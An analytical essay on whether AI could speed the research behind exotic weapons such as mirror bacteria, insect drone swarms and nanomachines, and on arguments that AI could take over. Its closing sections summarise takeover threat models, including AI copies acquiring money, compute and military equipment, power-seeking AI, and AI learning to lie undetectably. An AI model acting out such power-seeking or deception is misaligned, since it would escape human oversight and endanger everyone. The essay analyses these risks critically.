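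In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and a technical report set out their reasons. Immune systems might miss a mirror bacterium because they recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

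The scientists recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria stop, and that funders not fund it, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. They did not want to stop all mirror chemistry, because single mirror molecules can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines. They thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. The early response came mainly from scientists and research funders, who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict.

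*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes mirror bacteria among the things that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) might produce, but the scientists who warned about these bacteria expected them to come from advances in ordinary biology. Their warning is the closest that specialists have come to endorsing a fear like grey goo, and they made it without assuming diamond parts or machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds. Chemistry works almost identically for mirror-image molecules, so mirror bacteria could very probably live just as ordinary ones do.

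It is less certain that mirror bacteria would thrive, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. Some biologists think the danger is overstated, but nobody can safely settle the question by making one. Mirror bacteria would be useless to almost any army because nobody could control where they spread. Like grey goo, they would appeal mainly to people who wanted everyone to die, or to an AI that did not need anyone alive.

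People would probably first notice mirror bacteria as an unexplained disease, perhaps in plants or animals. By then it could be too late to contain them, so preventing their creation matters much more than it does for most germs. Still, some defences do not depend on the handedness of molecules. Air filters and protective suits block particles by size, and ultraviolet light damages mirror molecules as well as ordinary ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment and using germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors to defend against engineered pathogens in general, and both should help against mirror bacteria.

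### A drone for every person

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that a hangar could hold a drone for every person on Earth. This claim doesn't depend on new chemistry. According to a footnote, a drone the size of a large beetle takes up 16 cubic centimetres, so 10 billion of them take up 160,000 cubic metres. The example hangar measures 76 by 180 by 19 metres, or about 260,000 cubic metres.

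The footnote contains an error. It describes the drone's box as 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, which is 32 cubic centimetres, not 16. At that size, 10 billion drones would not fit, but 8 billion would just fit if packed with no space between them, filling 256,000 cubic metres. Bee-sized drones of one cubic centimetre each would fit easily, since 8 billion of them take up 8,000 cubic metres, a cube with sides of 20 metres.

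So the claim about volume is roughly correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from it that such drones "could potentially be built quickly and secretively", but this does not follow. The size of the hangar is very weak evidence about the factories needed to fill it, and no evidence about whether a drone that small could fly to a particular person and kill them.

### What the smallest drones can do

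Researchers have made impressive progress with insect-sized robots. MIT News reports that a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology weighs less than a paperclip and can fly at up to two metres per second for more than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), which would give it a range of roughly two kilometres in still air. But it received its electricity through a wire, and cameras around the laboratory tracked its position. In 2025, a team at Berkeley flew a 21-milligram robot without a wire, but it too carried no energy source of its own and relied on an external magnetic field to drive it.

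Energy storage is the hardest part to shrink. Insects burn fat and sugar, and fat holds about 39 megajoules per kilogram, while a good lithium battery holds less than one. A bee can fly for kilometres on a tiny meal, but a robot of the same weight has to carry a battery that leaves little room for anything else. Insects show that long flights at this size are physically possible, but not that a battery can power them. Better batteries or tiny fuel-burning engines would help, and AI might make real progress in materials research.

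Drones that carry their own power are usually larger. The World Economic Forum (2022) reports that the Black Hornet, a military reconnaissance drone that fits in an adult's palm, can fly for up to 25 minutes and two kilometres and costs $200,000. Armies buy it in small numbers, so mass production could make it far cheaper. But the Black Hornet carries only cameras, and the extra weight of a lethal payload would shorten its flight. In *Bugbots could achieve big things*, from the US National Science Foundation, the roboticist Sawyer Fuller calls insect-sized robots "inherently safe around people" because being hit by one doesn't cause an injury.

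Even a gentle breeze, which blows at more than three metres per second, would carry a drone as slow as the MIT robot backwards. To find one person, a drone would also need an onboard camera and enough onboard computing power to steer around obstacles and recognise its target. AI could probably help more with computing than with energy, because better software can do the same job with less computation. A fruit fly navigates with only about 140,000 neurons.

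Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, conclude that micro-drones are unlikely to do much more than reconnaissance because of limits on power, range, processing and payload. That still seems right for the robots of 2025. A mass attack in the near future would use drones the size of a hand or larger, and a hangar would hold far fewer of these than of insect-sized ones.

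### Making and delivering billions

Maas and colleagues ask whether lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, could cause a global catastrophe. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several world regions within minutes to several years. They think near-term swarms would probably not reach that threshold, mainly because of production and cost.

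About five million consumer drones were sold in 2020, and forecasters expected 9.6 million a year by 2030. At the 2030 rate, making 8 billion drones would take more than 800 years. Military production was far smaller. In 2019, the defence publisher Janes estimated that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

The war in Ukraine soon made that estimate obsolete. Ukraine's government reported that the country made more than two million drones in 2024 alone, mostly cheap short-range models. If half of them each killed one person, they would reach the million-death threshold, so the number of drones is no longer much of an obstacle for a state. But most of Ukraine's drones need a human pilot, many miss their targets, and the targets are close to the front line. Killing a million people in several parts of the world would require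 full autonomy, a high success rate and a way to deliver the drones. The difficulty of production is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2023, but the difficulty of delivery is still a strong one.

Maas and colleagues discuss an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that killing 100,000 people with drones would cost about $40 million, if each drone costs $100, half of them succeed and delivery doubles the price. They compare this with about $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, not counting the aircraft, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. Drones would therefore not be a cheap alternative for a state that already has nuclear weapons, but they might appeal to one that doesn't, since they need no fissile material.

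Extending Aguirre's figures to everyone on Earth gives a cost of $3.2 trillion, roughly what the world's governments spend on their armed forces in a year. No small group and almost no state could afford that. Turchin suggests that drones might have to cost less than $1 each before swarms could become a global catastrophe. He adds several other conditions, including that defences fall behind and that armies adopt swarms as a strategic weapon. Even then, he thinks drones would be unlikely to cause extinction, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

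Maas and colleagues also consider the objection that each drone could carry a weapon able to kill many people. They reply that the supply of that weapon would then limit the attack. It would really be a chemical, biological or nuclear attack delivered by drone, and the argument about billions of cheap drones would no longer matter.

The biggest delivery problem is getting the drones from the hangar to within range of their targets. A drone with a range of two kilometres can reach an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. Covering just 1 per cent of the world's land would take almost 120,000 launch points, each with vehicles or people to bring the drones there. Larger aircraft could carry them, but the attack would then also need a huge air fleet, which would be much harder to hide than the drones.

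### Who would notice, and what would help

A single tiny drone is very hard to notice. Bluth, in *Invisible Systems, Visible Consequences*, argues that below about a gram, the main worry shifts from a drone hitting somebody to people being unable to detect it, trace its owner or recover it. That is a good reason to worry about spying and perhaps assassination. Being hard to notice matters less for an attack on millions of people, because the attackers would have to order huge numbers of batteries, motors and chips, and arrange factories, test flights and transport. Maas and colleagues think a terrorist group would struggle to prepare on that scale unnoticed.

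Automation could weaken this protection. Going from 5 million drones a year to 8 billion takes between ten and eleven doublings of output. MacAskill and Moorhouse think factories run by AI and robots might double production every few years or even every few months. At one doubling every six months, output would reach 8 billion a year in a little over five years. One more factory might then go unnoticed, as a small centrifuge plant might, and a government could claim it made toys or farm equipment. But the threat would come from whoever owned all that industry, most likely a state rather than a small group.

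MacAskill and Moorhouse say that building and operating a drone swarm currently costs much less than defending against one. This is a fair concern for the larger drones now used in war, which can destroy vehicles and fly through open doors. Defenders can jam radio links, fire guns or lasers, and send up interceptor drones. But fully autonomous drones do not need a radio link, and a large enough swarm can exhaust the other defences. In 2020 the US Navy was discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones.

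Insect-sized drones should be easier to defend against in some ways because they are so weak. Closed windows, fine mesh and even a strong fan would stop most of them, and their batteries run down quickly. None of this would protect people caught outdoors without warning, and many homes in hot countries have open windows. But mesh costs very little, people already use it to keep out mosquitoes, and it would work even if nobody identified the attacker or shot down the drones.

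## Whether AI could do the missing research quickly

A power source for insect-sized drones, a portable fusion trigger and a reliable way to build with diamond would all require discoveries that nobody has made. People have worked on some of these problems for decades, but AI might solve them much sooner if it could do decades of research in months. How much it could speed up the research depends on the kind of work each problem requires.

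### Thought, simulation and experiment

Some problems can be solved by thought alone because the relevant facts are already available. A mathematician proving a theorem doesn't need to measure anything, and a codebreaker attacking a published cipher can do all the work on a computer.

Simulation helps when people know the equations but can't solve them by hand. Physicists have known the equations for atoms and electrons for about a century. Solving them exactly takes too much computation for all but the smallest molecules, so chemists use approximations, which they have to check against measurements of real atoms. Other problems need physical experiments from the start, because nobody knows the relevant facts or because a machine has to work outside a computer.

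| Weapon | Unsolved step | Work it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Much lighter fission bomb | Getting a useful yield from a far smaller device | Simulation, then test explosions |
| Cheap fissile material | Smaller or cheaper plants | Some simulation, but mostly building and running equipment |
| Pure fusion bomb | A portable trigger | Simulation, checked by large experiments |
| Isomer bomb | A usable trigger, a chain reaction and bulk production | Measurements on real nuclei |
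| Antimatter bomb | Vastly more efficient production, and storage | New ideas, then accelerators and traps |
| Weapons from atomically precise manufacturing (APM) | Reliable reactions, moving parts and mass production | Simulation, checked by experiments on single molecules |
| Free-living replicator | A complete machine that works in the open air | All the work for APM, then trials of whole machines |
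| Insect-sized drones | Energy storage and onboard navigation | Experiments on batteries or engines, simulation for navigation |

None of these steps can be done by thought alone. Designing a crude fission bomb on paper required little besides thought, and the young physicists at Livermore did it in the 1960s.

AI could help a great deal with simulation, especially in chemistry, where better approximations would save many experiments. But the two simulations of building with diamond gave conflicting results, and the attempt on real diamond never got far enough to show which was right, so a third simulation would not settle the question.

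### A century in a decade

The most detailed argument for speed is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together these would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year, a growth rate of 2,400 per cent, which is why they say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort.

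This growth would matter most once AI could do as much research as all human scientists combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it within a few years.

Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, they calculate that total effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress at today's rate. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of self-improvement. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which by their model would bring more than three centuries of progress.

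They then allow for slow experiments by rounding the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiplying it by ten. They compare the resulting 10,000-fold requirement with projected growth of at least ten-billion-fold. Their own conservative table gives only ten-million-fold growth, but that is still a thousand times more than they need.

The tenfold allowance is the weakest part of the argument because it has no calculation behind it. It also assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for slow experiments. If a test takes a year and the next test depends on its result, a million more researchers will still have to wait a year.

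MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for fields that barely move. They add that AI could get more out of each experiment, because it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best ones. AI could also reanalyse old data and use simulations where they are good enough, while people, and later robots, ran more experiments in parallel.

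The reply about averages is sound for their purpose, but it doesn't show how quickly AI could do the research for a particular weapon. Rapid progress in economics won't produce antimatter, which would have to come from high-energy particle physics, one of their examples of a field that expensive experiments hold back. Choosing experiments better is more relevant, because it could help even in the slow fields.

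"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates tenfold acceleration by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade, which leaves about 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. The example shows well how rushed political decisions would be. It is less realistic about building the bomb, because faster work by physicists would not have shortened the time concrete took to set in the plants.

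Yudkowsky and Soares expect experiments to matter much less. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would need few tests and that AI could think 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a year of human thought would take about 53 minutes. Faster thinking would not shorten an experiment, so their argument depends on the AI needing few of them.

The best precedent is AlphaFold, which has predicted more than 200 million protein structures that would have taken an enormous amount of laboratory work to measure. It needed few new tests because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured during the previous half-century. Nobody has a comparable collection for mechanosynthesis, where the Ottawa company's main published results come from fewer than a thousand attempts at a handful of reactions. A superintelligence might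 manage with less data than AlphaFold, but nobody knows how much less.

### What intelligence can't hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers what would limit millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He suggests asking what else would limit research once intelligence is plentiful, just as a lack of planes limits an air force however many pilots it has.

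His list begins with the speed of the outside world. Cells grow and materials react at their own pace, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Data can also be lacking. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but need measurements from a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and physical laws set absolute limits. He also includes human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials.

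Human constraints would slow a weapons programme less than a medical one, because a cult or a hostile AI wouldn't wait for ethics approval. But unlike medical researchers, it would have to hide its experiments. The other limits apply to weapons at least as strongly as to medicine.

Amodei still thinks AI could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, partly because many of them could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A weapon that needed only such a realisation would be very worrying, because slow experiments wouldn't delay it. Portable fusion triggers and cheap antimatter are different, because capable people have looked for them and can say fairly exactly what is missing.

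He expects intelligence to find ways round many limits in the long run, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments. In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asks how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck has no way round it. Only a physical law that rules out a way round would justify that confidence. But the possibility of an unknown shortcut is no reason to expect a particular weapon soon, and finding the shortcut may itself take experiments.

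The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what happens after an invention. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with earlier technologies that took decades to change the economy. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that this would be true even if AI improved itself. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

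In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, summarises how real-world testing would slow progress. Developers have to wait for their systems to fail in real conditions, and people may refuse to be test subjects in the meantime.

This argument is convincing for products that millions of people have to trust, but weapon makers don't have to win customers' trust and may not mind a high failure rate. The need to learn by doing could still be a serious obstacle for them. Unlike a self-driving car company, which can learn from millions of journeys, the people running a secret nuclear programme might not dare to set off even one test explosion.

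### If thinking took no time

Suppose a project takes ten years, and its researchers alternate between thinking and experimenting, which includes building the equipment and waiting for results. Even if AI reduced the thinking time to nothing, the experiments would still take as long as before.

| | Experiments take 20% of the time | Experiments take 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 years | 10 years |
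| Thinking is instant | 2 years | 8 years |
| Thinking is instant and half the experiments are unnecessary | 1 year | 4 years |
| Thinking is instant and nine tenths of the experiments are unnecessary | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |

If experiments take a share *s* of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, instant thinking would make the project 1/*s* times faster. That is five times faster if experiments take 20 per cent of the time, but only 1.25 times faster if they take 80 per cent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up thought beyond 10,000 times human speed would barely help, because eight years of thinking would already take only seven hours.

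Doing a century of research in a decade means going ten times faster. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, it would have to halve the time spent on experiments if they make up 20 per cent of the research time, and cut it to an eighth if they make up 80 per cent. The number and length of the experiments therefore matter far more than the speed of thought, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right to emphasise how few tests a superintelligence might need.

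Economists ask a similar question about how far one input can replace another. Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *E* the amount of experimenting, with both equal to 1 today. If each is a strict bottleneck on the other and they matter equally, the rate of progress might be 2 ÷ (1/*T* + 1/*E*). Ten thousand times more thinking, with no more experimenting, would then not quite double the rate, and no amount of thinking could more than double it. If thinking can always make up for some missing experiments, the rate might instead be √(*T* × *E*), and the same increase in thinking would make progress 100 times faster.

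A factor of 2 and a factor of 100 lead to very different expectations about weapons, yet both formulas are reasonable and treat thinking and experiments as equally important. In effect, Amodei expects research to follow the bottleneck formula at first and the more flexible one later. Nobody has measured which formula better fits research on fusion triggers or mechanosynthesis. The bottleneck formula is probably closer for fissile material, because the time is spent building and running plants.

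### AI research in late 2026

AI has made its most impressive progress on problems that need no physical experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, although real water can't flow infinitely fast. This is a major mathematical result, but it doesn't give anyone a new machine.

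*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July, reports a result closer to a weapon. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. AI can therefore quickly find dangerous things that specialists have missed. But HAWK was a published mathematical scheme, so the model had everything it needed to study. A researcher looking for a fusion trigger has no published source that shows how a new design would behave.

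Research on AI itself is a useful intermediate case because it requires experiments, but those experiments run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same in every trial, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for at most 40 hours in total. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

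Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 2.3 figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency at reaching a good result has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, however much computing they used, has not accelerated and still doubles about every 14.6 months.

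If AI could save as much time on physical experiments, the eight years in the table would fall to about three and a half. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to score. They also gave the models the problem to solve, and solving a given problem is only part of research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to propose research based on papers available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models did about as well as human researchers at picking broad directions but much worse at finding concrete approaches. This test is imperfect because an AI could have a good idea that nobody else has tried.

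Success also varies a lot with the type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own researchers' assignments without help. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. For work that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and for work of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the work they gave the agents, so the increase cannot be read purely as a gain in ability.

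METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

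In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster the researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so doubling overall progress through better methods alone means finding those methods perhaps two to three times faster. Finding them takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, as in the square-root formula, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve.

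OpenAI's survey of its own researchers suggests a much smaller effect. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the coding agents. In Cotra's simple model, that means the agents multiply research labour by only about 1.4 to 1.7. This doesn't refute the estimate of ten, because the two figures concern different companies and people answer hypothetical questions badly. The researchers may also have been reluctant to give up computing power because it had become the main limit on their work. Either way, making researchers ten times faster would only double the overall pace of progress, even in a field where experiments need no laboratory.

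### Laboratories run by AI

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI system that comes closest to doing physical research from start to finish. The system takes a scientific goal, photographs of a laboratory and a list of its equipment, then builds a simulated copy of the room and works out how to use the machines in it. Ordinary automated laboratories can run only the procedures their engineers built them for.

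In the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. It wrote a 236-command program for a robot that measures liquids into a plate with 96 small wells, then guided a robotic arm through 19 stages to seal the plate and load it into an instrument. The instrument kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and recorded how brightly each well glowed. To a mind working 10,000 times faster than a human one, those eight hours would seem like nine years. A person supplied the initial information and approved the plan.

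The engineering was impressive but the chemistry was modest, because the experiment varied the acidity and proportions of a recipe based on earlier work. Handling the equipment was difficult. To load another instrument, designed for human hands, the robot had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull out a drawer and position a plate to within less than a millimetre. The AI could work out such movements by trial and error, but too slowly for a chemical procedure, so the system saved the successful ones as ordinary programs and used the AI again only when something went wrong.

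Other systems have done laboratory work with materials. The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes ORGANA, which ran a 19-step electrical test of possible battery chemicals, and MatPilot, which mixes, grinds and fires ceramics and uses measurements of the results to choose what to make next. In biology, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes Robin, which combines hypotheses from published papers with laboratory experiments. A physical experiment is a strong check on an AI because the outcome doesn't depend on how confident the AI is. But it doesn't check the AI's explanation, and the AI can invent a reason for a correct measurement. This matters in a long project because a wrong explanation leads to the wrong next experiment.

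Claims about automated laboratories also need care. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, revised its claims about how many of its materials were new and whether it had made them successfully. It also cites a 2025 study in which models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably good at laboratory work.

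Many of the best results come from simulated laboratories. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports that an AI agent wrote a valid laboratory procedure on its first attempt 97 per cent of the time in three simulated laboratories, for chemistry, biology and materials science. *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (2026) describes a system that models catalysts, materials that speed up reactions. By learning from earlier runs, the system raised its success rate on one difficult calculation from 41 to 84 per cent across 600 surfaces. These systems could save chemists a lot of work, but a valid procedure can still produce a useless material. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, warns that its test uses "virtual worlds, not real wet labs".

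AI has solved famous mathematical problems, but its physical results are mostly small variations on established chemistry. This is partly because an AI can practise mathematics or programming millions of times and find out at once whether it was right, while samples, access to instruments and waiting times limit how often anyone can repeat a physical experiment (*ChemWorld*, 2026). Robots are also clumsier than people, and far fewer researchers have worked on automated laboratories than on coding agents.

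The gap is therefore poor evidence that AI can't understand chemistry or engineering, and it could narrow quickly, as earlier gaps in mathematics did. Clumsy robots may not matter much to a state, which can have human technicians follow the AI's instructions. They matter more to an AI acting for itself, since any technician it hires might ask questions. But even perfect robots would have to wait eight hours for the quantum dots, and it is unclear from the published results how many experiments a more capable AI could skip.

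### Factories that build factories

AI could also relieve the bottleneck by making equipment plentiful, through what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion. Factories today need workers, so adding machines without adding workers eventually stops raising output. If AI and robots could do nearly all skilled physical work, they could mine materials, make parts and build more robots and factories, so output could keep doubling without more people.

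The argument is plausible in principle, since an economy already makes nearly everything it needs to make more of itself. The timing is much less certain. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect people to help build the first capable generation of robots, with AI designing the robots and managing the workers, so growth would start gradually.

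Robots would also take time to get cheaper. The price of solar panels per watt has dropped more than 200-fold since 1976 while total capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, a fall of about 27 per cent with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same pattern, making them ten times cheaper would take about seven doublings, so the total number ever made would have to grow nearly 150-fold. Manufacturers could complete the first doublings quickly, while robots were rare, but later ones would need huge amounts of metal, electricity and factory space.

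More equipment helps most when researchers can run many tests at the same time. A thousand automated laboratories could each test a different battery material, so researchers might develop a power source for an insect-sized drone much sooner. The extra laboratories would help less with a fusion trigger if researchers had to learn from the failure of each large machine before they could design the next, as happened with Livermore's lasers.

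## How these scenarios are used in arguments about catastrophe

Some of these weapons may never be possible, and others could take decades of slow experiments. How much that matters depends on whether someone is predicting a scenario such as grey goo or offering it as one example of what a very capable AI might do. Evidence that refutes the prediction may do little to weaken an argument that uses grey goo only as an example.

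### Four uses of the same weapons

| Use | What the writer claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Somebody has a real chance of building this weapon | A physical limit, or repeated failures and missed dates |
| Illustration | Events might go roughly like this | A flaw that all the similar stories share |
| Lower bound | A superintelligence could do at least this | Good evidence that it could not |
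| Stand-in | Some weapon that nobody has imagined will turn up | Only general limits that apply to any weapon |

Writers often mix these uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology, and add "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated". The drone swarms are a forecast that people can check against battery capacity and factory output, but nobody can check the last item that way.

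Yudkowsky and Soares use a weapon story as an illustration. Part of their book follows a fictional AI that defeats humanity, but in *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to the book, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They point out that a story soon becomes very unlikely even if every turn is plausible. For example, ten turns with a 70 per cent chance each would all happen less than 3 per cent of the time. They argue that the outcome can still be easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to it. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

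This is a fair point, so one broken step does not refute the argument. But the routes have to differ in what they require. If ten scenarios all need a secret factory, a reason why secret factories fail would count against all ten.

Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to make a more ambitious argument. In *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 essay that describes diamondoid bacteria, he calls the scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. He reasons that if a person can think of a plan that would work, a much more intelligent AI should be able to find one at least as good.

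That reasoning is sound only if the plan would work. If somebody has jumped two metres, a better athlete can jump at least two metres, but a drawing of somebody jumping three metres doesn't show that anyone can. Yudkowsky thinks that published analyses of nanotechnology have established "physically attainable lower bounds". They have for some things, such as the strength of diamond parts, but not for a complete machine that copies itself in the open air. Presenting the scenario as a lower bound makes it sound cautious, but it then needs better evidence than if it were presented as an illustration.

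A firmer lower bound would start from things that exist. Plagues have killed large parts of populations, and states have built thousands of nuclear weapons, so both kinds of destruction are certainly possible. An AI would still need the means to cause them. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes this point with strategy games, in which a small change to the starting position can make winning impossible for any player, however intelligent. The comparison is limited because a real AI could wait for a better position before acting.

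Using these scenarios as stand-ins for unforeseen weapons relies on history. A list of possible weapons written in 1900 would have left out the atomic bomb, and today's lists surely have gaps too. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks in the next century at about 1 in 30, higher than his figure for nuclear war. But the atomic bomb was also very expensive and needed huge factories. Past surprises are no reason to expect the next one to be cheap and easy to hide.

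### Taking over without exotic weapons

Some well-known arguments that AI could take control of the world don't depend on a new kind of weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants for AI safety, makes one in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He calls Bostrom's route, through superintelligence and advanced technology, the "standard" argument, but in his own he assumes that AIs are only about as capable as people.

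Karnofsky's argument rests on how many AIs there could be. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and persuade or pay people to own property for them. Eventually they could build large amounts of ordinary military equipment, or take over other people's by breaking into the computers that control it. Karnofsky mentions bioweapons as one option, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He assumes that the AIs would cooperate against humanity, because he wants to know whether they would win.

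In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) considers whether AIs would try to take power as well as whether they would succeed. He gives a probability to each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true:

- By 2070, people can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power (65 per cent).
- They have strong incentives to build it (80 per cent).
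- Building a safe version is much harder than building one that looks attractive but would seek power (40 per cent).
- Some of these systems do seek power, and cause enormous damage (65 per cent).
- They permanently disempower nearly everyone (40 per cent).
- That counts as an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent, an estimate Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022. No premise mentions a weapon. He lists hacking, money, computing power and automated factories only as examples of how an AI might gain power. He also stresses that moving from seeking power to getting it is "non-trivial", and that research and manufacturing can need equipment that people would notice.

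The wider case for worrying about AI therefore does not depend on nanomachines or tiny bombs, but such weapons would affect how much warning people could expect. An AI that could make a decisive weapon in one small laboratory might go from looking harmless to being unstoppable in a single step. Without such a weapon, it would first have to acquire computers, robots and human helpers, and each of these would give people another chance to notice and respond.

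One of Yudkowsky's main claims is that people must make a dangerous AI safe on the "first critical try" because a failure would kill everyone. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that there is no sharp line beyond which a failure would be fatal. They expect AIs to pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They compare this to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer humanity. Such a stage is more likely if exotic weapons are hard to make.

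A long middle stage would still not guarantee safety. Carlsmith expects weaker AIs to misbehave in ways that serve as warnings, but he doubts that warnings are enough. Punishing an AI for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody detects. He also points to climate change, which governments still have not solved, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. Karnofsky adds that revolutions often have warning signs too, yet people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

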